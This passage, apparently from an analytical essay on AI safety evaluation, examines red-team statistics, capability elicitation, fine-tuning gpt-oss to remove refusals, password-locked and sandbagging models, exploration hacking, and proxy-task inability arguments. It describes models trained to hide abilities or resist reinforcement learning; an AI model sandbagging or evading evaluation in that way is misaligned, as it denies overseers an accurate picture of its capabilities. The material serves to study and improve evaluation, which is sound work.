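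The strength of this evidence also depends on how often the attack breaks acceptable models. Kaur considers an attack that breaks 85% of acceptable models and 90% of unsafe ones. Five independent failures of this attack cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 7.6. In the earlier example, where the attack broke only 10% of acceptable models, a single failure cut the odds by a factor of nine. Resisting an attack that breaks nearly every model may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

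Teams sometimes report coverage to show how widely they searched. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores it as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search triggered a failure. This helps check that an automated search does not keep finding the same flaw. But it doesn't measure the share of possible attacks the search tried in each category, and it leaves out any category nobody has thought of. A category with no recorded failures may be safe or poorly searched.

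People still find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. Hundreds of people had more chances than one program, but a real system may also face hundreds of attackers, so the participants' combined result is the relevant one. A developer who had relied on the automated search would have found no successful attack in nearly a third of the scenarios that people could break.

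A developer whose red team finds nothing can still make a useful claim by describing the attackers instead of calling the attack the strongest known. Suppose 30 skilled people, working separately, each have 40 hours, a chat window and a full description of the defences, and none of them gets a harmful answer. By the rule of three, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of similar people would succeed under those conditions. The number of trials is 30, even if they sent thousands of prompts, because each person's prompts build on the same ideas.

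That bound also covers similar people with less time, since anyone who succeeds in 10 hours has succeeded within 40. It covers people who know less about the defences, provided the participants used their extra knowledge well. It does not cover people who can fine-tune the model, who speak a language that none of the 30 spoke, or who read about a new jailbreak the following month. If 1,000 people similar to the 30 attack the model, the bound allows about 100 of them to succeed, and any of them could publish the method.

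## Whether maximum elicitation puts a ceiling on capability

A developer could worry less about jailbreaks if the model could not do the dangerous thing at all, because an attacker who got past its refusals would gain little. Safety researchers call this case for safety an inability argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety.

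A model may score low only because nobody tried hard to get a high score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless the testers also report how they elicited the ability. A developer who wants an inability argument therefore uses capability elicitation and reasons that, since the evaluators tried harder than any user could and the model still fell short, no user will get more from it.

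Let C(m) be the score that the model reaches under elicitation method m, E the methods that the evaluators tried, and U the methods that users will ever try. The developer's conclusion is

max C(m) over U ≤ max C(m) over E.

To treat the evaluators' best score as an upper bound, the developer has to assume that:

1. The evaluators have at least as much skill, data and computing power as any later user, and tools at least as good.
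2. Elicitation methods work better the more effort goes into them.
3. The model cannot hold back while the evaluators use these methods.
4. Nobody finds a better method later.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Developers may not even argue that their elicitation methods match what the people they are worried about would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point because it listed elicitation methods without showing such a match.

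### OpenAI's search for the worst case

OpenAI used a version of the argument when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in 2025. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so tests of the released version would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could make it do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could.

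Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The adversary cannot build a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on an existing one. The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, in a version internal to OpenAI.

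The training had two aims. The first was to remove refusals, which took only a short extra stage that rewarded the model for complying. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The second aim was to raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had classified o3 as below "High", its safety framework's threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

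For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. Most of the improvement came from the browser and the absence of refusals. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although some of its training data targeted that skill. On four external tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The study's summary that the model stays below o3 therefore fits the internal tests better than the external ones.

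Training helped less in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges held back from training, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also used five simulated networks, each requiring a chain of steps, and no model completed any of them without hints. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points.

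Retrying was a partial exception. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public source code for flaws, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The researchers concluded that releasing the model would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not treat the study as a complete risk assessment, because OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards.

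### Ceilings and comparisons

Some of these results are estimates of the most the model can do, and others only place it relative to another model:

| Result after fine-tuning | Kind of claim | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than experts at finding protocol mistakes | Ceiling | Better data, tools or training methods |
| No simulated network completed without hints | Ceiling | The same |
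| Below o3 on most internal tests | Comparison | Better elicitation of gpt-oss |
| Little better in biology than existing open-weight models | Comparison | Better elicitation of any of the models |

The comparison with other open-weight models can be somewhat unfair and still be useful. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them. If one of them matches gpt-oss at its best without fine-tuning, it is at least as capable, and where gpt-oss leads, the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. This bias makes the release look riskier than it was. But this kind of comparison does not limit the total risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, open models could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

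The comparison with o3 is reassuring only to someone who accepts OpenAI's view of o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how gpt-oss compares with o3, but not how far either model is from High.

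OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. It had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which in practice limited how hard anyone searched for the worst case.

The assumed budget is also less generous than it looks. METR notes that the study left out actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the retrained version. An attacker with no money could download it. With open weights, the first assumption therefore has to cover the best-resourced actor who shares their work, regardless of the attacker's own budget.

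Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of maximum elicitation. Their training data were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The software around the model was simple. They did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Nobody can take back the weights once they are released, so a later user can try to improve on any of these.

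A ceiling from 2025 is therefore weaker evidence now. Wallace and colleagues judged the best models of the time to be well below expert attackers in cybersecurity. By October 2026, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cited a report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. This progress doesn't by itself make gpt-oss more capable, but newer models can write better training examples and tools for older ones. Wallace and colleagues tried training on examples from a precursor of o3, which didn't help, but they couldn't try examples from later models.

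### Testing elicitation on models with a known secret

Researchers test elicitation methods on models built to hide an ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and used the score with the password to judge how much they had recovered.

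For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a whole solution. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

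The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well below its own score with the password. This is a problem for putting a ceiling on superhuman abilities, because nobody can write a good demonstration of something no person can do.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, just a way to tell good answers from bad, but it can't reward a good answer unless the model produces one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it worked when the weak behaviour was good enough to succeed occasionally, and slowed down or failed otherwise. A model might exploit this. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning on selected tasks while still performing well on related ones. A score that stays flat during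 reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of inability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and the blue team had to work out which. The blue team classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' activations, and two when the rules also allowed training.

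Yet training on one correct demonstration of a task brought out the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, although for one of them the researchers found this only after the game. Detecting sandbagging was harder than eliciting the ability, because training sometimes improved innocent models too. This difference helps the ceiling argument, since an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was holding back before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the tested task.

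However, the demonstration had to come from the right task. A sandbagging model named Oak hid only its skill at capture-the-flag challenges, and training it on other tasks did not reveal that skill. Training the models to stop refusing did not raise either sandbagger's scores and generally lowered them. An evaluator who removes refusals and then trains on harmless substitute tasks could miss an ability hidden as selectively as Oak's.

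Training can add ability as well as uncover it. Oak's score rose by about 35 points after training on one demonstration, but by only 13 with the password. Added ability makes the estimated ceiling too high, which errs on the safe side, at least if users could do the same training.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning, since such a model might adapt to the evaluator's attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues found a hint of this in very small models, which took two to four times as much data to unlock when they had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. Finke and colleagues argue that if a test model's secret is easy to extract, a method's success reflects the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. They built test models that resist prompting and some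 kinds of further training, but they do not claim that these models would resist every method.

### Whether some methods are stronger than others

If elicitation methods had a fixed order of strength, an evaluator could use the strongest and skip the rest. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide one. It compared several methods on password-locked models and on a harder kind, in which circuit breaking also scrambles the model's internal processing when the password is absent. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the earlier paper found that fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering (adding a fixed adjustment to the activations) could not, and so recommended that evaluators fine-tune.

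Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, repeated such a comparison in November 2026 on two of the Elicitation Game's test models, both made from the same Mistral model. These are the shares of questions answered correctly without the password:

| Method | Password lock only | With circuit breaking |
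|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Light fine-tuning (a small set of added weights) | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Putting five examples in the prompt scored 19 points higher than light fine-tuning on the first model and 28 points lower on the second. The best method depends on how the model hides the ability, which an evaluator does not know in a real case. Writing the start of the answer worked well on both models, but it isn't a safe default either, because on a chat-trained version of Mistral with circuit breaking it reached 25.4%, compared with 34.0% for light fine-tuning.

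The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs that varied a good deal, with a spread of about 12 points for light fine-tuning on the first model. If that spread is a standard deviation and the runs follow a bell curve, the best of five would average about 53%, still below the 57.8% from examples in the prompt, so keeping the best run would not have changed the order. More data might have changed the order, since the study's main experiments used only four demonstrations for fine-tuning.

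On most of the models that Che and colleagues tampered with, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt. On the password-locked Mistral, however, prompting did better, even though fine-tuning requires more access. If a developer had fine-tuned this model, measured 39% and reported that as its ceiling, anyone with chat access could have exceeded it by 19 points by including five worked examples in the prompt.

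Le and colleagues showed in August 2026 that the low ranking of steering was partly a result of how people had done it. Let h be a model's activations at some layer, and v a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from withheld ones. Earlier steering added a fixed amount along v. Le and colleagues instead replaced the model's position along v with the position t that it has when it answers honestly:

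h → h − (h · v)v + tv.

In one small model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, therefore leaves it below the threshold. Across 11 password-locked models, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning.

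This result weakens the assumption that nobody will find a better method, but less than it might seem. Steering caught up with fine-tuning but did not clearly surpass it, so a capability ceiling based on fine-tuning would still have held for these models. Only an evaluator who had based a ceiling on the older kind of steering would have had to withdraw it.

The new method also had help that an evaluator would lack, because Le and colleagues took the honest position from examples of the model answering with the password. When they built a reference without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. On a circuit-broken model that they built themselves, the method recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Fine-tuning had done much better on Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken Mistral, so an evaluator who knows the general technique used to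 hide an ability may still not know which method will recover it.

Measured recovery also depends on how the model's answers are scored. Le and colleagues tested steering on the circuit-broken model from the Elicitation Game. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%.

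### When more effort gives a lower score

The second assumption, that more effort makes a method work better, is false for several of these methods. Full fine-tuning changes far more weights than light fine-tuning but scored 11 points lower on the password-locked Mistral. In one of Le and colleagues' models, editing five well-chosen layers recovered all of the hidden performance, while editing about 23 recovered 45%.

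As with attacks, evaluators can fix this by keeping the best score from everything they try, including half-finished runs and the simplest prompts, and then confirming that score on new questions.

When the best score stops rising, the elicitation method may have reached its limit even if the model has not. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, and adding more copies did not raise the score. This suggests that more voting would help little. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not score higher, because voting cannot supply a browser, better training examples or any other help that all the copies lack.

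### Giving evaluators an advantage

Evaluators usually have weeks and a small team, while users have years and may number in the millions. If both work under the same conditions, users will probably find something the evaluators missed. Evaluators who want an upper bound on capability therefore need an advantage, such as a version of the model without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, or demonstrations by experts.

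As with tampering tests, the value of fine-tuning access depends on whether users have it too. If the developer publishes the weights, the evaluator has an advantage over users only if it has better data, more computing power or more skill.

Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability testing for OpenAI according to Lawfare's author page, wants companies to test versions of each model that they have specially trained to do a dangerous task. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he says that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was little public evidence of it following through. A commenter who helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. The later gpt-oss study is a clear example of what Adler asked for.

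Special training does not cover everything that users can add. Another commenter on Adler's post observed that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the company releases it, because people keep building better software around it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning on demonstrations does not measure what a model gains from tools. Evaluators therefore have to test the trained version with the best tools available, instead of testing each separately and taking the higher score.

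The evaluators' advantage at the time of testing may still not last. A developer can allow for this by adding a slack η, as for languages, equal to the most by which later users will exceed the evaluators' best score. Suppose the evaluators reach 45% on a test and the developer considers 60% dangerous. The claim that users will stay below the dangerous level holds if η is 10 points (a maximum of 55%) but not if it is 20 (a maximum of 65%).

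Developers could estimate the allowance η by retesting old models. They would take a model they tested a year ago, apply today's best methods and tools, and measure how far its score rises above the ceiling they reported at the time. If five old models all stayed within the allowance, and the next model were like a random draw from the same group, the developers could say with 95% confidence only that the next model's chance of exceeding it is below about 45%. A single overrun would be more informative, because it would show which kind of improvement the evaluators had failed to allow for.

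## Whether failing an easier task rules out a harder one

Many inability arguments rely on a proxy task. For example, evaluators would not let a model attack a real hospital network, so they have it try to break into a practice server. If it fails, they conclude that it could not carry out the real attack. This reverses the hardest-case inference by reasoning from failure on an easier task to failure on a harder one.

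If the dangerous task requires the proxy as a step, failing the proxy necessarily limits success at the dangerous task. If the proxy only seems easier, this conclusion holds only under the assumption of monotone difficulty.

### Steps that a model cannot skip

Suppose an attack on a network has three steps: getting in, moving around without setting off an alarm, and taking control of the equipment. A model succeeds at them 90%, 80% and 5% of the time. Then

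P(all three) ≤ min(0.9, 0.8, 0.05) = 0.05,

because every successful attack includes a success at the third step. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds at the whole attack 3.6% of the time. If it manages the third step only on occasions when it also manages the other two, the figure is 5%, and no other pattern of dependence can raise it further. The dangerous task contains the proxy as a crane's heavier load contains the lighter one, so the evaluator needs no theory of which tasks models find hard.

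The 5% has to describe the step as it would occur in the attack. Evaluators often start the model at the third step, in an environment someone else has prepared. A model that had broken in by itself might know the network better and do better from there. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises a related worry about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in front of it. A model that narrowly fails separate tests of every component skill might learn enough during a real attempt to succeed.

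A failed test also leaves some uncertainty about the success rate. If the model fails the third step in all 30 independent attempts, the rule of three puts its success rate on that step below about 10% with 95% confidence, and the same limit applies to the whole attack. An evaluator who tests all three steps and then reports the lowest limit is more likely to report one that is too low. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and an error in any of them could make the reported limit wrong, so the risk could reach 15%. Naming the bottleneck step before testing avoids this added risk.

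### Other routes, tools and helpers

The bound disappears if somebody can get around the step. With the same three success rates:

| Situation | Highest possible success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| The model works alone and needs all three steps | 5% |
| A second route avoids the third step and works 30% of the time | 35% |
| The model can make 20 independent attempts at the third step | 64% |
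| A person does the third step | 80% |

*Declare and Justify*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that the safety argument would be weak if evaluators failed to anticipate a path. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify the claim that a proxy skill is necessary for misuse by people, if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify that claim for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find a method that no human would use and that does not require the proxy skill.

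A different problem arises when a person works with the model, because the model then only needs to do the steps that the person can't. Suppose someone can write malicious software but not a convincing email in Japanese. A model that fails every test of writing malicious software can still write the email. The failure shows that the model could not carry out the attack alone, but a safety claim about misuse has to cover the model and the person together. The evaluator would need to test each step that some likely attacker can't do.

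A tool can have the same effect as a helper. A model that cannot do long calculations reliably may do them perfectly with a calculator, so testing it without one gives little evidence of what a user could do with the model and a calculator.

Developers sometimes say that an easier task is necessary for a harder one but give reasons that only show it is easier. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, quotes Anthropic on "pwn" challenges, in which the player exploits a flaw in a program to take control of it. Anthropic called consistent success at these "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningfully helping with cyber operations, because real systems usually run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated intrusion. Those facts suggest that real targets are harder than the challenges, but they don't show that an attacker has to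 exploit a program at all, since many intrusions start with a stolen password or a deceptive email. The challenges may still be a good proxy for attacks that depend on software flaws, and a developer could limit the claim to those.

### Tasks that people find easy

An evaluator who treats a proxy task as easier only because people rate it so is assuming that models fail in the order people expect. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption on three families of language models, using problems such as additions and anagrams. On average, the models did better on problems that people consider easy. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. A model that failed an easy problem could therefore still solve harder ones.

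The clearest evidence from current models comes from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks that experienced engineers wrote for software projects they knew. Seven models attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation between their scores on individual tasks was only 0.42, so the tasks that were hard for one model were not always hard for the other. On 14 tasks their scores differed by at least 40 points, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

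Having only five runs per task explains little of this disagreement. Based on how much scores varied between runs, correcting for that noise would raise the correlation between the two models' scores only from 0.42 to about 0.45. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that a random pair of tasks had opposite orders of difficulty for the two models about 36% of the time. If an evaluator ranked the tasks by Astra's scores and assumed that Opus would fail any task ranked harder than one it had already failed, the evaluator would often be wrong.

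The benchmark probably overstates how much models differ in which programming tasks they find difficult, because its makers picked tasks that were hard for current models. Leaving out the tasks that every model does well narrows the range of difficulty, which usually lowers a correlation. Results were more consistent on the hardest task, where all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. An inability argument is therefore safer when the proxy is far easier than the dangerous task.

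The most striking reversal in the benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. On a task about cancelling jobs in a program called Asynq, Opus scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came sixth overall, averaged 75.6%. The graders give zero to any change that breaks certain rules, such as a ban on editing the project's own tests, and Vrdoljak and colleagues present this task as the clearest example of those rules affecting scores. Opus may have done much of the job but broken a rule. Across the benchmark, the 11 Opus runs that lost all their credit this way would otherwise have averaged 43%. Giving zero is reasonable for an engineer deciding whether to accept the change, but an attacker would not care about the rule, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities should look at the score before this penalty.

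*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with people on the New York Times Spelling Bee, which gives players seven letters and asks for as many words as they can make, each containing one required letter. For each of 58 puzzles, the researchers knew what share of 10,000 players had found each word. They tested 39 configurations of Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on the same puzzles. The correlation between what people missed and what models missed ranged from 0.28 to 0.42.

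Some of the easiest words for people were among the hardest for the models. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. Players could use hints, which may have raised their scores. Leaving "data" off a list doesn't show that a model doesn't know the word or can't produce longer ones. GPT-5-mini found 78% of the words that use all seven letters, compared with 68% of all the words at its best setting, perhaps because the instructions called those words especially valuable. An evaluator who counts every omission as an inability will report many inabilities that the models don't have.

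### What METR's time horizons allow

The best evidence in favour of ordering tasks by difficulty comes from METR, which ranks software tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time t:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t).

The time horizon is the value of t at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The formula assumes that success falls as tasks get longer, which fits METR's software tasks well overall. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that human time predicted difficulty well across the whole set. This supports an inability argument, because a model that fails most one-hour tasks will usually fail most ten-hour tasks of the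 same kind.

However, the support applies to average success rates. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, so its predicted success rates are 50% on two-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. An evaluator randomly picks one task of each length, and the model fails the shorter one. If monotone difficulty held for individual tasks, the model would certainly fail the longer one too. Under the fitted curve, it still has a 23% chance of passing, because one failure gives almost no information about the other task.

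Failing many short tasks is more informative than failing one. If the model fails all of 30 randomly chosen two-hour tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its average success rate on such tasks is below about 10%. If success rates fall as tasks get longer, the same limit holds for the average over longer tasks of the same kind. The evaluator still can't rule out that the model reliably succeeds at about one task in ten.

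Success rates often do seem to divide up this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. If METR's simpler curve gave the right chance for every run and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have had the same result throughout, but 83% did. A low average is therefore more likely to come from near-certain success on a few tasks than from a small chance of success on every task, and someone who wants to do harm can look for one of those few tasks.

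Human time is also a better guide to task difficulty in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. In that range, an evaluator has almost no basis for treating the shorter task as the easier one. Human times can also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

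Outside software, ranking tasks by human completion time is less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR in which human time predicted success poorly on questions about videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A curve fitted to programming tasks therefore gives little support to the claim that a model can't plan a laboratory procedure.

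METR's latest results suggest that models can do worse at a short task than at a much longer one of a different kind. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research and development (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring an argument presumably takes a person far less time than the longest programming tasks that the best models can do. An evaluator who ranked all tasks by how long they take people would have taken the models' weakness at scoring arguments as evidence that they couldn't do a day's programming.

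A gap between tests and real work may strengthen the argument that a model that fails an easier task can't do a harder one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, on real work inside two companies with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation relies on another index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if test tasks are tidier than real tasks of the same length, a model that fails the tidy ones should do even worse on average with the messy ones. This gives some reassurance about attacks that involve weeks of messy work, but less about an attack that resembles a test.

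### The assumptions behind company reports

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind an inability argument and justify each one. For a model that already exists, *Declare and Justify* lists three:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones.
3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

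Claims about a developer's future models need further assumptions. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and treat further training as safe while those skills are absent. That works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and appears much later. Suppose the precursor appears at 10 units of training compute and the dangerous ability at 25. A developer who tests at 8 units and next at 32 will miss the precursor in the first test and find the dangerous ability already present in the second. The two could also appear together if the same improvement causes both.

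Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and have outside experts review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the reviewers were not convinced. This rule is demanding because, as they also say, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own. Applied strictly, it would stop even a developer whose model had failed every test. Publishing the assumptions is useful even without the power to stop development, because it would show whether a company regards its proxy as a necessary step or just an easier task.

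The reports that companies published in 2025 often left this unclear. Stein-Perlman examined those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the companies mostly did not explain why their results implied safety. Three of the examples show how the reasons and the evidence failed to match:

| Claim | Reason given | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks dangerous abilities in biology and related fields | It does not consistently get users through "key bottleneck stages" | The results shared were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison |
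| OpenAI's models lack dangerous cyber abilities | They do not do well enough on professional hacking challenges, among other tests | The score that would count as well enough, although one system reached 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 is below Anthropic's threshold for bioweapons | It scores below various limits, and below Claude Opus 4 | What most of the limits mean |

Google DeepMind's reason has the form of a necessary-step argument, the strong kind. But multiple-choice questions test knowledge about a subject, and a model could fail them and still help someone through a bottleneck, or pass them and be no help. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4 doesn't show that a weaker model is safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 itself might be dangerous.

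Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is usually the relevant one for an argument that a model can't do a task, because users can also try more than once.

One reader of the post asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended the high thresholds, arguing that a model can do very well on the tests and still be of little practical use, because real work requires remembering things over long periods and continuing to learn, which the tests do not. That is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for safety, because the company can't argue from failure on a proxy test that the model passed. The same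 reader could not see why Anthropic considered one of its two models possibly dangerous and not the other. Stein-Perlman doubted that the results changed what companies did, and so was unsure how much the reports mattered.

Outside assessors can check reasoning that a company won't publish, but the public may still have to take the conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers can tell where the argument is incomplete, which was often impossible with the 2025 reports. They still can't check whether the argument is sound.

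### When models pass the proxies

An argument that a model cannot do a dangerous task depends on the model failing an easier proxy task, and models have been failing fewer of these tests. Passing a proxy does not show whether the model can do the dangerous task, so the company has to find a harder proxy or a different argument.

Biology tests became too easy early on. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory work, appeared in July 2024. Transformer reported that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in experimental instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of the test was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's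 report on the Claude 4 models did not repeat this and said only that the models were below the threshold.

Harder tests saturate as well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even its enlarged set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate precisely the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An argument that a model cannot do a task depends on the top of that interval, so a developer could not have used this test to rule out 40-hour tasks, even though the best estimate was less than a third of that length.

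Models may soon pass a proxy task that they now fail. On METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, if the best models had an even chance at tasks that take people 20 hours, the best models eight months later would have an even chance at 80-hour tasks. Models have taken longer to pass tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on these tasks within a year, so an inability argument based on them would also need frequent retesting.

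Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the publication Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction soon proved partly right for the most capable models. In 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic would not rule out that Opus 4 could give such help. Anthropic still relied on an inability argument for the weaker Sonnet 4. Developers can also still make such arguments about abilities that models clearly lack, provided that the proxy task is a necessary step in the dangerous task or much easier than it.

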